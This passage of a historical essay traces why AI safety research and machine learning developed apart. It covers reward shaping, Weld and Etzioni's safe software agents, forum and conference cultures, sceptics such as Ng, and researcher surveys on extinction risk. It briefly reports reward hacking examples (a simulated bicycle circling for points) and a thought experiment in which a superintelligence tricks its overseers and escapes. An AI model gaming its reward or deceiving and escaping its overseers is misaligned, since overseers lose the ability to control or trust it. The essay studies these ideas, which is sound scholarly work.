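An example with invented numbers shows why. Suppose the goal is 100 metres away and the program earns one point for every metre it moves closer. Riding straight there earns 100 points. A circle that takes the bicycle 10 metres closer and then 10 metres back earns 10 points, so 11 circles earn 110, and the program can keep circling for as long as the experiment lasts.

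The following year Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and the textbook author Stuart Russell, all of the University of California, Berkeley, worked out which extra rewards are safe. They discussed the bicycle and a similar case from simulated football, in which a player that received a reward for touching the ball learned to stay beside it and touch it as often as possible. Their solution starts by giving every state *s* a number Φ(*s*), called its potential. For the bicycle, this could be minus the distance to the goal. The extra reward for moving from state *s* to state *s*′ is then

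*F* = *γ*Φ(*s*′) − Φ(*s*)

where *γ* is a discount factor, which makes later rewards count for less. If *γ* is 1, the extra rewards along a route through states *s*₀, *s*₁ and *s*₂ add up to

[Φ(*s*₁) − Φ(*s*₀)] + [Φ(*s*₂) − Φ(*s*₁)] = Φ(*s*₂) − Φ(*s*₀)

The middle term cancels however long the route is. A circular route ends where it began, so its total is zero. In the example, the bicycle earns 10 points on the way out and loses 10 on the way back. Ng, Harada and Russell proved that rewards of this form never change which behaviour is best. They also proved that no other form of shaping guarantees this when the designer does not know in advance how the world responds to the program's actions.

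This was a theorem about reward hacking with a practical remedy, and it required almost no computing power. But it solved a narrower problem than Wiener's. It protects the original reward from the designer's hints, and assumes that the original reward is right. If it were applied to Wiener's war machine, the machine would learn faster and still win by the wrong definition of victory. Researchers who wanted faster learning got what they needed from the theorem and had no reason to ask where a correct reward comes from.

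### Weld and Etzioni's call for safe agents

*The First Law of Robotics (a call to arms)* (1994), by Daniel Weld and Oren Etzioni of the University of Washington, addressed safety directly. Starting from Isaac Asimov's fictional rule that a robot may not harm a human being, Weld and Etzioni asked how to define harm formally, how a program could avoid it without an impossible amount of calculation, and what the program should do when avoiding harm conflicts with its orders. They warned that society would reject autonomous agents unless there was a credible way to make them safe.

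Their own work was on "softbots", programs that carry out a user's requests by giving commands to a computer. Such a program might free space on a disk by deleting files that its owner needs, because nobody has told it to keep them. Weld and Etzioni proposed two kinds of instruction to prevent this. "Dont-disturb" forbids the program to make a given condition false. For example, it could restrict the program to deleting files that have a backup. "Restore" allows the program to make a condition false temporarily if it makes the condition true again by the end. They showed how a planning program could check each step against these instructions while building its plan, before acting.

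Weld and Etzioni did not need a capable system or a large computer for this. They also presented the paper at the main American AI conference during the AI winter, so the slump did not make all discussion of harm unacceptable. But their method required a symbolic planner with a description of its actions' effects, and a person who could list in advance what mattered. It offered little to people who trained neural networks, which have no such list to check. The expected market was also slow to appear. Haigh writes that in the 1990s it seemed plausible that software agents would soon roam computer networks on people's behalf, but few did. Without such agents in use, there were no accidents to make the question urgent.

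### Which questions needed scale

Researchers did need large training runs to study some safety questions. One is whether a trained system will model the people who oversee it and deliberately deceive them. Ofria's programs could not help answer this, because they reacted to particular inputs without representing anybody. Two other questions are whether a system that understands a request will do what the person meant, and how people can check work in many fields that they could not have done themselves. The shortage of computing power is a good explanation for the lack of experiments on these questions before the 2010s.

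A lack of computing power does not explain the neglect of simpler experiments. A researcher in the 1990s could have measured how often programs scored well without doing what the score was meant to reward, and whether this happened more often as the search for high scores became more thorough. Sims's simulator would have worked for both measurements, since running it for more generations would have made the search more thorough. Ofria's problem could have led to a study of how to test systems that have been selected for passing the test. Weld and Etzioni had already listed questions about side effects that someone could have tried to extend to learning programs. The answers might not have applied to systems a billion times larger, but they would have given safety writers better evidence than the tank story.

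Somebody could also have collected the examples in 1998, the way Lehman and colleagues did in 2018. They knew of no earlier collection, and they assembled theirs by writing to mailing lists and asking people for their stories.

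## The view that separate institutions kept the communities apart

Eliezer Yudkowsky could have used a collection like that in 2006, when he relied on the doubtful story about tanks. But the researchers with first-hand examples shared them with one another, and he wrote for a different audience. On the institutional view, this kind of separation kept the two fields divided. Safety researchers had their own forums, funders, vocabulary and ways of judging work, so they could make a career without convincing anyone in machine learning, and machine learning researchers lost nothing by ignoring them.

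### Forums and funders

Since 2009 much of the discussion of AI safety has taken place on LessWrong, a forum that Yudkowsky helped start for people who want to reason better. The AI Alignment Forum is a more selective offshoot for alignment research. Authors join it by earning "significant trust" from existing members, according to *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, an article in the online AI publication Transformer. The suggested route is to post a lot of good alignment work on LessWrong, and the moderators say that a job in alignment is not enough. A machine learning professor who wanted to join would normally have to start by posting on LessWrong.

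The two communities also had separate funding. US federal agencies have shown little interest in funding alignment research, so most non-profit safety groups turned to donors connected with effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with limited resources. The best known of these donors, Coefficient Giving (until recently Open Philanthropy), has given more than $205 million since January 2024 to groups preparing for very powerful AI. Dan Hendrycks and Thomas Woodside, who work on safety from within machine learning, put the median US National Science Foundation grant in computer science at very roughly $500,000 in 2022. One such grant supports a single doctoral student for about five years, and $205 million would fund about 400 such grants.

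The field had few donors and researchers, so people in it tended to know one another. METR, a non-profit that tests the most advanced AI models, began as a project of the Alignment Research Center, whose founder had worked at OpenAI. METR has since hired people from Coefficient Giving. Alex Altair, an independent researcher who was recruiting for a new team, told Transformer that taking on someone he already knew was much easier than vetting a stranger, who was "literally a random person from the internet".

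### Ahmed and colleagues on the safety community

The most detailed study of these arrangements is *Field-building and the Epistemic Culture of AI Safety*, a 2024 ethnography by Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues, who worked at CITP, Princeton's technology policy centre. They call the people they studied an "epistemic community", meaning a group with shared values and ways of producing knowledge, and they asked what holds it together.

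They looked at the community's online forums and career advice, AI forecasting, safety research papers, and prize competitions. They begin with an imagined computer science student who joins a student group, reads Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and follows the forums. The student then takes a job building language models at a technology company and reads safety papers from the forums in the evenings. In their account, recruitment and research reinforce each other, because the forums that draw people into the field also supply its ideas and readers. They conclude that several overlapping communities, interested in effective altruism, existential risk and the long-term future, have merged into one. Its members now work across technology companies, universities and policy organisations, which gives them a lasting influence on how other people think about AI.

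*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026), which proposes a code of conduct for the field, uses the study to warn that close networks and shared jargon, which help the community get things done, may also leave everyone holding the same opinions. It also notes that the community relies heavily on trust and reputation, and that Ahmed and her colleagues do not propose any minimum standard of quality for research.

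A bigger limit for the history of the division is that the study describes one community without comparing it to another. Machine learning also depends on reputation. Hendrycks and Woodside describe how a student with one lucky early paper gets better collaborators, more money and more citations, sometimes long after the work has stopped being useful. Without a comparison, nobody can tell whether safety researchers rely on trust unusually heavily. The study also describes the community at a late stage, when its members held jobs throughout the technology industry and were no longer cut off from machine learning, whatever they read outside work.

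Ahmed and her colleagues deliberately left out the AI ethics community, which studies present harms such as discrimination by hiring software. The divide between safety and ethics is different from the one between safety and machine learning, but it is also sharp. Roytburg and Miller found in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* that over 80% of collaborations stay within either safety or ethics.

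### Gebru and Torres on ideology

Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who founded the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), and the philosopher Émile Torres go much further. They coined the acronym TESCREAL for seven movements that they regard as one bundle: transhumanism, Extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. According to *The TESCREAL Bundle*, DAIR's page about their 2024 paper, they wanted to explain how artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system able to do most of what a human mind can do, became a dominant goal in AI.

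Gebru and Torres argue that the values behind much of the goal of building AGI come from twentieth-century Anglo-American eugenics. They think the eugenicists' racism, ableism and other prejudices remain widespread in the movement to build it, and that its members use words such as "safety" to escape accountability for the harm their systems do. They want researchers to stop trying to build an all-knowing system and instead work on defined tasks that people can write safety protocols for.

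This account of AI safety's origins is partly right. Yudkowsky developed his early ideas on the Extropians mailing list, and his institute at first meant to build an advanced AI itself. But a safety researcher can accept this and still reject the conclusion, because an argument's origin does not determine whether it is sound. The calculation about the coffee and the off switch gives the same answer whoever does it. People could also reach the worry without these movements, as Norbert Wiener did by considering a checkers program and Weld and Etzioni did by considering software that might delete somebody's files. Keeping AI to defined tasks would not remove Wiener's problem either, since his bottle factory had a well-defined task.

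Gebru and Torres also divide the field differently, putting the people who want to build AGI and many of the people who fear it on the same side, against researchers with narrower aims. This division may help explain why safety researchers and AGI companies later found it easy to work together. It does much less to explain why most machine learning researchers, who were working on narrow tasks, did not ask what happens when such a task has the wrong goal.

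### What each side counted as a result

Hendrycks and Woodside, writing for safety researchers who did not know machine learning, describe a field that advances by measurement. Somebody turns a vague problem into a benchmark, a fixed set of test questions with a score, and hundreds of groups compete to raise the score. Researchers prefer scores that a computer can calculate, because human judges are slow, expensive and inconsistent. A good benchmark makes even small improvements visible, so they add up. Theory gives little guidance in deep learning, so the best researchers try many ideas and keep the few that work, often without being able to say why.

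Machine learning researchers publish at a handful of conferences. A doctoral student at a leading university typically publishes two papers as lead author at the top conferences in five or six years. Working on an idea without an experiment or a score was a poor use of that time, and most ideas about safety had neither. For example, the proof that no simple reward for shutdown makes an ideal agent obedient does not set a record on any benchmark. *How to get more academics enthusiastic about doing AI safety*, a forum post, points out that there was no public benchmark for safety that people trusted. Experts had to think hard about a paper instead of just checking whether it had beaten the best previous result, and this made safety work harder to do, publish and fund.

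On the forums, a good argument counted as a result. In the interview *David Krueger on AI alignment in academia and coordination*, Krueger describes one such argument, about a superintelligent system that people allow to answer only one yes-or-no question a day. The system notices tiny rounding errors in its hardware, infers from them what the outside world must be like, and finds a plan to trick everybody and escape. The people who tell this story don't know how clever a superintelligence would be, so they assume that it is arbitrarily clever. As with Omohundro's "sufficiently powerful" systems, no experiment could count against this story. A machine learning researcher had good reason to be impatient with it, but would have been wrong to dismiss the corrigibility result, which was a proof. Newcomers, however, met both in the same place and in the same vocabulary.

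Forum writers had sensible complaints about conference peer review. At the main machine learning conference in 2014, the organisers split the reviewers into two committees and had both review the same tenth of the papers. Each committee rejected 57% of the papers that the other had accepted. The figure would have been 77.5% if decisions were random and zero if the committees agreed completely, so the reviewers were only about a quarter of the way from chance to complete agreement. Reviewing is also slow. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety organisation Apollo Research, told Transformer that even the fastest conferences take about three months, which at the frontier of AI is like "three years in the rest of the world".

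A three-month wait for publication is a fair reason to avoid conferences now, when new language models are released every few weeks. It would have been a poor one in 2005, when releases were less frequent and a safety paper would not have become outdated in that time.

Even bad peer review forced authors to find out what other people had already done. A researcher who writes for both forums and journals warned other forum users that they could easily mistake their work for progress when, under review, it would be "quickly demolished as duplicative of work you're unaware of". Transformer reports that specialists in language processing are similarly frustrated with newcomers to mechanistic interpretability, the study of what individual parts of a trained network do. They complain that the newcomers don't engage with the usual academic venues and so rediscover existing methods.

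### Who shut out whom

The warning about duplicated work was a comment on a post by Krueger, whose testimony about a taboo on extinction risk supports the idea that machine learning researchers kept safety out. In the post, *Publish or perish*, Krueger (2023) instead blamed safety researchers. He recounted conversations from the previous year in which he had urged those outside universities to publish at machine learning conferences. They told him that everyone they wanted to talk to was already working with them, that they did not know how to write machine learning papers, that they were too busy, and that nobody wanted to do it.

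Krueger also gave a more cynical explanation. He said that not publishing is a good way to build "a moat around your research", because anyone who wants to work on the subject has to talk to you, and no more experienced rival will make your work obsolete. Several readers objected. One argued that the journals were the ones with a moat, since many charge for access while anyone can follow a link to a forum post. Another thought that people exaggerate the drawbacks of writing academic papers because writing them is boring. Krueger answered that he wasn't accusing anyone of bad motives, only saying that their behavior protected them from competition, whatever their reasons.

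The most persuasive objection concerned the trade-off between writing papers and doing other work. One reader wrote that thousands of people already have to produce conference papers to keep their funding, and that it is not obvious what another dozen would add. A researcher who applies neuroscience to alignment said that he had reached far more neuroscientists by blogging and talking to them than he would have with papers. He sometimes read a published paper closely and contacted its author, who told him that he might be the first person outside the author's own circle to have read it that closely. Another reader replied that this researcher was unusually energetic, and that a beginner without a doctorate needs some record that strangers can check.

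Some safety researchers also had a principled reason for staying apart. One commenter on *The academic contribution to AI safety seems large*, a post arguing that ordinary academic work helps safety a great deal, wrote that alignment probably needs focused attention and that research aimed at something else will probably not help much with the core problems. If that is right, copying the habits of machine learning would have been a mistake, though an insular group would also believe this. Hendrycks and Woodside noticed that effective altruists gain from thinking that their friends are doing the most important research, while researchers who make AI more capable gain from thinking that there is no catastrophe to worry about, because otherwise they would have to feel guilty or change what they work on.

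Concerns about AI safety met plenty of ridicule. Hendrycks and Woodside wrote in 2022 that "safety" and "value alignment" were generally toxic words in machine learning, and that researchers often called discussions of superintelligence "not serious" or "science fiction". Naomi Saphra, who studies the inner workings of language models at Harvard, told Transformer that academics had been suspicious, as they would be of "someone who's trying to recruit you to their religion". *The Need for ML Safety Researchers* (2018) quotes a newspaper report in which Oren Etzioni said that the people worried about superintelligence were philosophers, social scientists and writers, and that among AI scientists theirs was "very much a fringe argument". Etzioni had co-written the 1994 call for safe software agents, and he had never objected to work on preventing harm, only to work on a kind of machine he thought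 remote.

The two accounts fit different periods. There is good evidence that machine learning researchers looked down on AI safety before about 2015, and students who chose it risked a career in a field with no ordinary grants. Even then, researchers could sometimes publish safety work if they wrote it in the form their colleagues expected, as Weld and Etzioni did in 1994. The claim of exclusion would be stronger if its supporters could point to a number of good safety papers that conferences had rejected.

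For the early 2020s, the critics have the better case. *AI Development for the Public Interest* (2021) notes that safety still had no independent conference, but that workshops and panels on it had become regular events at the major AI conferences. The people Krueger spoke to in 2022 therefore had somewhere to present their work. They would surely have mentioned it if conferences had been rejecting their papers, but the reasons they gave were all about convenience. Krueger's evidence is thin, because he was retelling a few conversations in stylised form to make a point. Still, he had no obvious motive to leave out a complaint about machine learning reviewers, since he had made the same complaint himself elsewhere.

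Theoretical work is an exception, because it still fits badly at the conferences. In early 2026 Dan MacKinlay and Jess Riedel announced a peer-reviewed journal for it in *An alignment journal coming soon*. They want papers that deserve closer checking than a blog post gets but that a machine learning conference would probably reject, for instance for not improving a familiar benchmark score. Donors will fund the journal, which will pay reviewers and have them write a guide to each accepted paper. The editors hope eventually to publish within about a month of submission. One reader thought the announcement would put off ordinary academics, and listed phrases such as "credibly status-accruing" and "counterfactually positive impact". An organiser replied that "it's just how we tend to talk" and that they had not been aiming at forum members.

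The separation caused a loss that nobody could make up later by changing their habits. Hendrycks and Woodside think that if more people had worked on safety inside machine learning in 2009, there would have been many more professors to train students in it by 2022. They doubt, however, that anyone in the late 2000s could have invented a safety technique that would still work on present systems, because deep learning replaced most of the methods of that time.

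### The safety engineers

Safety engineers were a third group, who had spent decades making systems such as flight aids safe and had little to do with either of the others. *A tale of two research communities* (2020), a University of York blog post by Francis Rhys Ward, introduces safety engineers and AI safety researchers to each other. Safety engineers start by writing down what a system must and must not do, then gather evidence from tests, mathematical checks and expert judgement that it meets those requirements. They had only recently turned to machine learning. One of their first contributions was to divide the life of a learning system into stages, from collecting the data to running the finished product, and to list what engineers should be able to show at each stage.

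The engineers' idea of safety differs from the one on the forums. Wang (2024), in *Contesting AI Safety*, explains that conventional safety science tries to keep risk below an acceptable level during normal use of a technology. People concerned with existential risk mostly worry about rare disasters outside normal use, so a system could meet one standard and fail the other. The philosophers Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, consider defining the field simply as any research meant to reduce harm from AI. That definition would certainly include the engineers, but the philosophers find that it fits poorly with how AI safety researchers and organisations actually talk.

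Safety engineers could have taught both groups a good deal about testing. But their method depends on somebody writing down the right requirements, and that is where Wiener's problem begins. An engineer inspecting Wiener's bottle factory would have found that it met the requirement of maximum output. Ward, writing 60 years after Wiener's article, thought that each community could supply what the other lacked.

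The case of safety engineers supports the institutional view better than anything on the forums does. They had respectable jobs and a long record of work with real machines. Nobody ridiculed them or suspected them of religious recruitment, and they had no reason to hide their work from competitors. Yet having different employers and different problems was enough to keep them and machine learning researchers apart for decades. Ordinary specialisation, rather than deliberate exclusion, may therefore also explain much of the distance between machine learning and AI safety.

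Separate institutions cannot explain how the division began. Yudkowsky founded his institute in 2000, and LessWrong came later. Between Good's 1965 article and the mailing lists of the 1990s, people who worried about losing control of machines had no forum, donor or journal of their own. Anyone who wanted to pursue Wiener's question in 1985 would have had to work in an ordinary university department or company laboratory, among people who built machines, and hardly anyone there took it up.

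## The view that machine learning researchers were right to wait

Some machine learning researchers would say that nobody lost anything in 1985 by leaving Wiener's question alone, and that the long separation was mostly good judgement. They would argue that nobody can make a machine safe before knowing how it will work, that speculation about distant machines takes effort away from harms people suffer now, and that forecasts of human-level machines had been wrong for decades. Even if these arguments are all sound, they may not be what most researchers thought, so surveys of researchers' opinions also matter.

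### Ng and overpopulation on Mars

Andrew Ng, who had taught AI at Stanford and built it at Google, gave the best-known statement of this view in February 2015, when he was working for the Chinese search company Baidu. Elon Musk and the physicist Stephen Hawking had been warning that AI might wipe out humanity. In Splinter's interview *The case against killer robots*, Ng said he didn't work on preventing AI from turning evil for the same reason he didn't work on "combating overpopulation on the planet Mars".

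He explained that in a few hundred years people might be dying of pollution on a crowded Mars, and somebody might ask how he could fail to care about them. He answered that working on the problem now would achieve nothing. Some AI might likewise turn evil in hundreds or thousands of years, but he said that was so far away that "I don't know how to productively work on that". He repeated the comparison for years with small changes. *The Google of China Says Robots Will Take Your Job* (Higginbotham, 2016) quotes him applying it to killer robots, and in an answer on Quora he applied it to evil superintelligence.

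Ng was saying both that the danger was distant and that nobody knew how to start working on it. People tend to remember the first claim, but his conclusion depends more on the second, because a distant danger can be worth working on if the work is slow and somebody can see how to begin.

Ng thought the danger was remote because human-level AI would need significantly different algorithms and ideas. Programs that translated between English and Chinese had processed nearly all the parallel text in the world, far more than anyone could read in a lifetime, but still translated much worse than people who had seen a fraction of it. This was good evidence that those programs learned differently from people, but weaker evidence that a program must learn as people do to match them, because developers can also make up for inefficient learning with more data and computing power.

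He also said that most people he talked to did not think AI was on a path to consciousness, and he made a similar point about sentience to the Stanford Graduate School of Business (2017). That may reassure someone who fears a malevolent robot, but it doesn't address Wiener's concern, because the bottle factory in his example ruins its owner without being conscious.

Yann LeCun, another leader of deep learning and later chief AI scientist at Meta, took a milder position. A reader of *Andrew Ng dismisses UFAI concerns*, a forum post of March 2015 ("UFAI" stands for unfriendly AI), summarised a video in which LeCun said that human-level AI was not near, but agreed with Musk that it would raise important issues when it arrived. He thought that until then people should talk about the risk but not act on it, partly because the public already overestimated it. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio,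 who shared the Turing Award with LeCun, have since changed their minds about the danger, but he has not. TVW's *The AI Regulation Debate* (2026) reports that he considers the risk of an unstoppable AI takeover overblown. He thinks the biggest danger is "capture and centralized control of AI", because AI will control what information people get.

### Present harms

Ng also saw job loss as a more immediate problem. He expected AI to displace workers faster than industrialisation had displaced farm labourers, and in 2017 he complained that hype about evil AI was covering this up.

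Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023), in *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?*, developed the argument from present harms in more detail. AI researchers and company leaders had signed a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Lazar, Howard and Narayanan replied that a global priority has to be urgent as well as important. If the signatories believed that existing systems or their immediate successors might kill everybody, they should be shutting down their data centres. Since they were not, they presumably thought the danger depended on a scientific advance nobody could yet anticipate. In that case, harms from existing systems should come first, because people can study and reduce them now.

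Lazar and colleagues added that a malicious or careless person with AI's help could probably do whatever a rogue AI might do, and much earlier. They also distrusted company leaders who proposed rules that would strengthen their own position.

Lazar and colleagues' inference from the signatories' behaviour is weaker than it looks. The head of a company may believe that AI is dangerous and that stopping alone would only let a competitor take the lead. That may be a poor excuse, but it doesn't show that he thinks the danger is remote. Lazar and colleagues are more convincing when they ask why anyone should trust people to handle the risks of future AI if they won't do the hard work of handling present ones.

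However, the argument from present harms explains only the recent part of the division, because in 1985 there was hardly any safety research to divert effort from other work. Safety research and work on present harms can also overlap. In 1994, Weld and Etzioni tried to stop a program from deleting its owner's files. Such a deletion would be both a harm that existing software could do and a simple case of a machine pursuing the wrong goal.

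### The record of failed forecasts

Sceptics have historical grounds for distrusting predictions about AI. Simon predicted machines that could do every job in an organisation within 25 years, and Lighthill's correspondents expected superhuman intelligence by 2000, but neither arrived on time. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes a pattern called moving horizon bias, in which forecasters put human-level AI about 15 to 25 years away regardless of when they make the forecast. The evidence comes from a limited set of predictions. If the pattern is real, a forecast of 20 years is of almost no use to a researcher deciding when to start work.

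But if nobody can forecast AI, Ng's estimate of hundreds of years has no basis either. The failed forecasts of 1960 and 1972 are a reason to give a wide range of dates, which would include some early ones.

Sceptics still have reason to ask for better evidence, even about systems that exist. On 5 November 2026 METR reported that AI development at Anthropic was very roughly twice as fast as in previous years, mostly because of help from AI models. According to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at the company, but Anthropic removed the most important evidence from the published report as commercially sensitive. One sceptic wrote that the report "is missing too much". Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR and is among the most alarmed, agreed that the debate needed far more concrete evidence.

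### When to start

Stuart Russell's reply to the sceptics is that preparation should begin before the danger is near. How long before depends on how much time the work needs:

latest useful start = year the danger arrives − years the work takes

Yudkowsky counted 17 years from the perceptron to backpropagation, which can serve as a rough guess at how long one basic idea can take. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), a survey of 2,778 researchers carried out in 2023, gives a combined forecast of a 10% chance that unaided machines would outperform people at every task by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047. With that lead time, people would have to start in 2030 to be ready by 2047, but should have started in 2010 to be ready by 2027.

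The two answers are 20 years apart, and the choice between them depends on how much risk a person will accept. People insure their houses against events that have much less than a 10% chance of happening, so waiting for the even-odds date is hard to defend when the possible loss is very large.

Deep learning had not yet taken off in 2010, so anyone who started working on AI safety then would have been guessing at the design of later systems. David Duvenaud, a machine learning professor in Toronto, described the same difficulty in *Interview with David Duvenaud* (Gates, 2022), one of a series of interviews with AI researchers. When the psychologist interviewing him asked what policymakers ought to be doing, Duvenaud brought up the question of what people should have been doing in 1939 to prepare for nuclear weapons. He could think of no concrete action to recommend.

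The sceptics were probably right that nobody could have built a control system for an unknown machine. But their argument doesn't apply to training people or to measuring how often existing programs exploited flaws in their scoring, because neither required knowing what a human-level machine would look like. Sims could have made such measurements in 1994.

### What researchers told the surveys

Not everyone in the field shared Ng's view. The reporter who interviewed him also quoted Demis Hassabis, a founder of the AI company DeepMind, who had made an ethics board a condition of selling the company to Google. But the views of two famous people are not enough to establish what thousands of other researchers thought.

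The longest series of surveys comes from AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace. It has asked researchers who publish at leading AI conferences when they expect high-level machine intelligence, meaning AI that can, without help, do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* presents the fourth survey, and *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian business news site Portfolio, compares its results with the earlier ones.

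| Survey | Respondents | Even chance of high-level machine intelligence by | Years away | Median chance of extinction or a similar outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 45 | 5% |
| 2022 | 738 | 2059 | 37 | at least 5% |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 24 | 5% |
| December 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 18 | 10% |

In 2016, AI Impacts asked machine learning researchers when they expected human-level machines and how likely it was that the machines' long-run effect would be "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". The median researcher expected such machines within about 45 years and put the chance of an extremely bad effect at 5%. AI Impacts later also asked for the chance that AI would cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species".

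If moving horizon bias kept forecasts 20 years away, these expected dates would move one year later every year. Instead, they moved 19 years earlier between 2016 and 2024. A sceptic can point out that the last two answers, 24 and 18 years, are in the range where the bias is supposed to keep forecasts.

AI Impacts also asked about Good's 1965 argument for an intelligence explosion. According to *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), 29% of the 2016 respondents thought the argument likely or quite likely to be broadly correct, 21% thought the odds about even, and 50% thought it unlikely or quite unlikely. Opinion had hardly changed by 2022, when AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* found that 54% put the odds at about even or better, compared with 50% in 2016.

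Researchers disagree widely about the risk, which the averages don't show. Hanania, in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, points out that a quarter of the researchers in the December 2024 survey put the risk at 1% or less and another quarter at 25% or more. Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof* describes a similar split in a newspaper poll of 50 Nordic researchers and experts. Three mathematics professors in Gothenburg gave figures of 60 to 80%, while others found the evidence for a catastrophe very weak. A third group thought too little was known to give any number. This last answer is close to what the sceptics had been arguing, but a survey that reports only a median leaves it out.

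### Who answered

Most of the researchers AI Impacts wrote to did not reply. For the fourth edition of its survey, it sent invitations to 19,874 addresses of people who had published at six leading venues in 2023 and received 2,052 responses, or 10%. It analysed 1,580 of these after removing people it had invited by mistake. The response rate the year before was 15%.

If worried researchers were more likely to reply, the results would overstate how worried the field is. In the fourth survey, 51% of those who answered put the risk at 10% or more. In the extreme case, if every researcher who ignored the survey would have put it below 10%, the true share would be about 5% of the field. The response rate alone doesn't rule this out.

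Grace gives several reasons in AI Impacts' *FAQ* for thinking that nothing like it happened. The 2023 invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress", so few people could have known that the survey would include questions about extinction. About 95% of those who answered any question reached the end. AI Impacts paid respondents and sent repeated reminders to reach people with no special interest in the subject. Her best evidence is that respondents who said they had thought little or very little about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines gave a median risk of 5%, the same as everyone else.

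Grace is defending her own survey, but that last comparison is hard to dismiss. People who can barely remember thinking about a subject are unlikely to have spent 15 minutes on a survey to promote that subject.

Estimates were much higher in an audience that really did select itself. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that people who came to an event on AI risk at Harvard gave an average estimate of 50.5% before it began, compared with 16.2% among the researchers of 2023. Self-selection probably doesn't explain the whole difference, because the event took place more than two years later and the organisers had changed the question slightly.

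The surveys probably under-represent staff at the most advanced AI companies, which publish less and less at the conferences from which AI Impacts takes its names. Interviews provide more depth but have much smaller samples. Field (2026), in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, reports that 20 of 25 researchers named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks. They broadly agreed that AI would move from being an assistant to developing AI by itself, but disagreed about what would happen after that.

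### How wording changes the answers

AI Impacts instead asked some researchers when it would be possible to automate every occupation fully, meaning that machines could do any job better and more cheaply than people. In December 2024 the even-odds date for this was 2098, 56 years after the date for high-level machine intelligence. It should not have been later, because jobs consist of tasks, and machines that can do every task should be able to do every job. In 2016 the median answer for full automation was 100 years away.

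Researchers in 2016 thought human-level machines were either 45 or 100 years away, depending on the question. Anyone who quotes a single date from the series as the view of the field is therefore claiming too much, though the inconsistency doesn't mean that researchers had no opinion.

The risk figures have a similar weakness. Respondents who rarely think in probabilities may write 5% when they mean something far smaller, a concern that Grace discusses. She regards the answers as rough guesses, useful mainly for disproving the common belief that nobody who works in AI is worried.

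Campaigners are sometimes less careful. Aaron Scher of MIRI told TVW that the median researcher sees about a 10% chance that the technology "kills us all if we keep building it". The question researchers answered also covered outcomes in which people survive but permanently lose control of their future, so 10% is not an estimate of the chance that everybody dies.

### Belief, timing or attention

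From 2016 onwards, disbelief in the risk cannot have been the main reason the typical machine learning researcher stayed away from safety work. The median respondent thought the field's work might end in disaster, and a 5% chance of extinction is high by the standards of any other technology. However, the surveys began four years after deep learning took off, so they don't cover the decades when the two communities drifted apart.

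Timing explains more, since a researcher who expects human-level machines in 45 or 100 years can reasonably leave the problem to younger researchers. But support for safety research has not tracked the expected date very closely, as it should have if timing were the main obstacle. In 2016, 47% of respondents wanted the field to give AI safety a higher priority. *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021) reports 68% in a later survey of machine learning researchers, and in December 2024 the figure was 72%. Most of the rise came before 2022, when the expected date had moved by only two years. The date then moved 12 years closer in a single year, but support has risen only slightly since the 2021 paper.

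These surveys used different samples and wording, so the comparison is rough. The 2021 paper defined safety broadly enough to include making systems more robust and trustworthy, which a researcher could favour without thinking about extinction.

More researchers seem to have believed in the risk than paid much attention to it. Only about 10% of the 2023 respondents said they had been particularly interested in the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. In the December 2024 survey, 83% were substantially or extremely concerned that AI would make it easier to spread false information, while 46% felt that way about a powerful AI with badly set goals. Portfolio also mentions a study of more than 4,000 AI researchers in which only 3% named existential risk as their main concern when they could answer in their own words. This is probably a survey that Grace criticises for its 4% response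 rate. Still, the results are compatible, since a person can put the chance of catastrophe at 5% and worry more about other things.

People who had hardly thought about the subject also gave 5%, which may have been more a polite number for something strange they couldn't rule out than a considered belief. A researcher with that sort of opinion would have no strong reason to change what she worked on.

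Duvenaud's interview shows that even a researcher who cared a great deal about safety might do little about it. He was unusual in having spent hundreds of hours thinking about safety and in liking the company of people who worked on it. He said that he and his collaborators would identify a problem, then realise that all they could do was state it clearly and demonstrate it in a toy world. After some thought, the point seemed "totally obvious", so they gave up on the paper. Almost every time, somebody else then wrote the same paper, and it proved useful.

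## What brought the two back into contact, 2009 to 2023

By 2016, when AI Impacts ran its first survey, machine learning researchers and people who worried about control were attending some of the same meetings and signing some of the same letters. The usual explanation is that once deep neural networks began to work, their builders had a reason to think about control, and safety writers had real systems to study. The rival explanation is that a few advocates, a popular book and some rich donors made the subject respectable, and would have done so whatever kind of AI was succeeding.

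If deep learning renewed contact between the two fields, that contact should have begun after 2012, among the people who understood neural networks best. If advocates renewed it, it could have begun earlier and should have followed their publicity and money.

### The AAAI panel

Contact began earlier, though it was rather cool. In 2008 Eric Horvitz, a Microsoft researcher and then president of the AAAI, set up a panel on the long-term future of AI and chaired it with Bart Selman of Cornell University. Its members talked by email and phone for several months, then met at the end of February 2009 at Asilomar in California, where molecular biologists had held a famous meeting on recombinant DNA in 1975.

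*More on the AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures* (Wallach and Allen, 2009) lists 25 members of the panel. They include Andrew Ng, six years before his remark about Mars, and Oren Etzioni, who had called for safe software agents in 1994. Nobody from Yudkowsky's institute or Bostrom's is on the list, nor are Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun.

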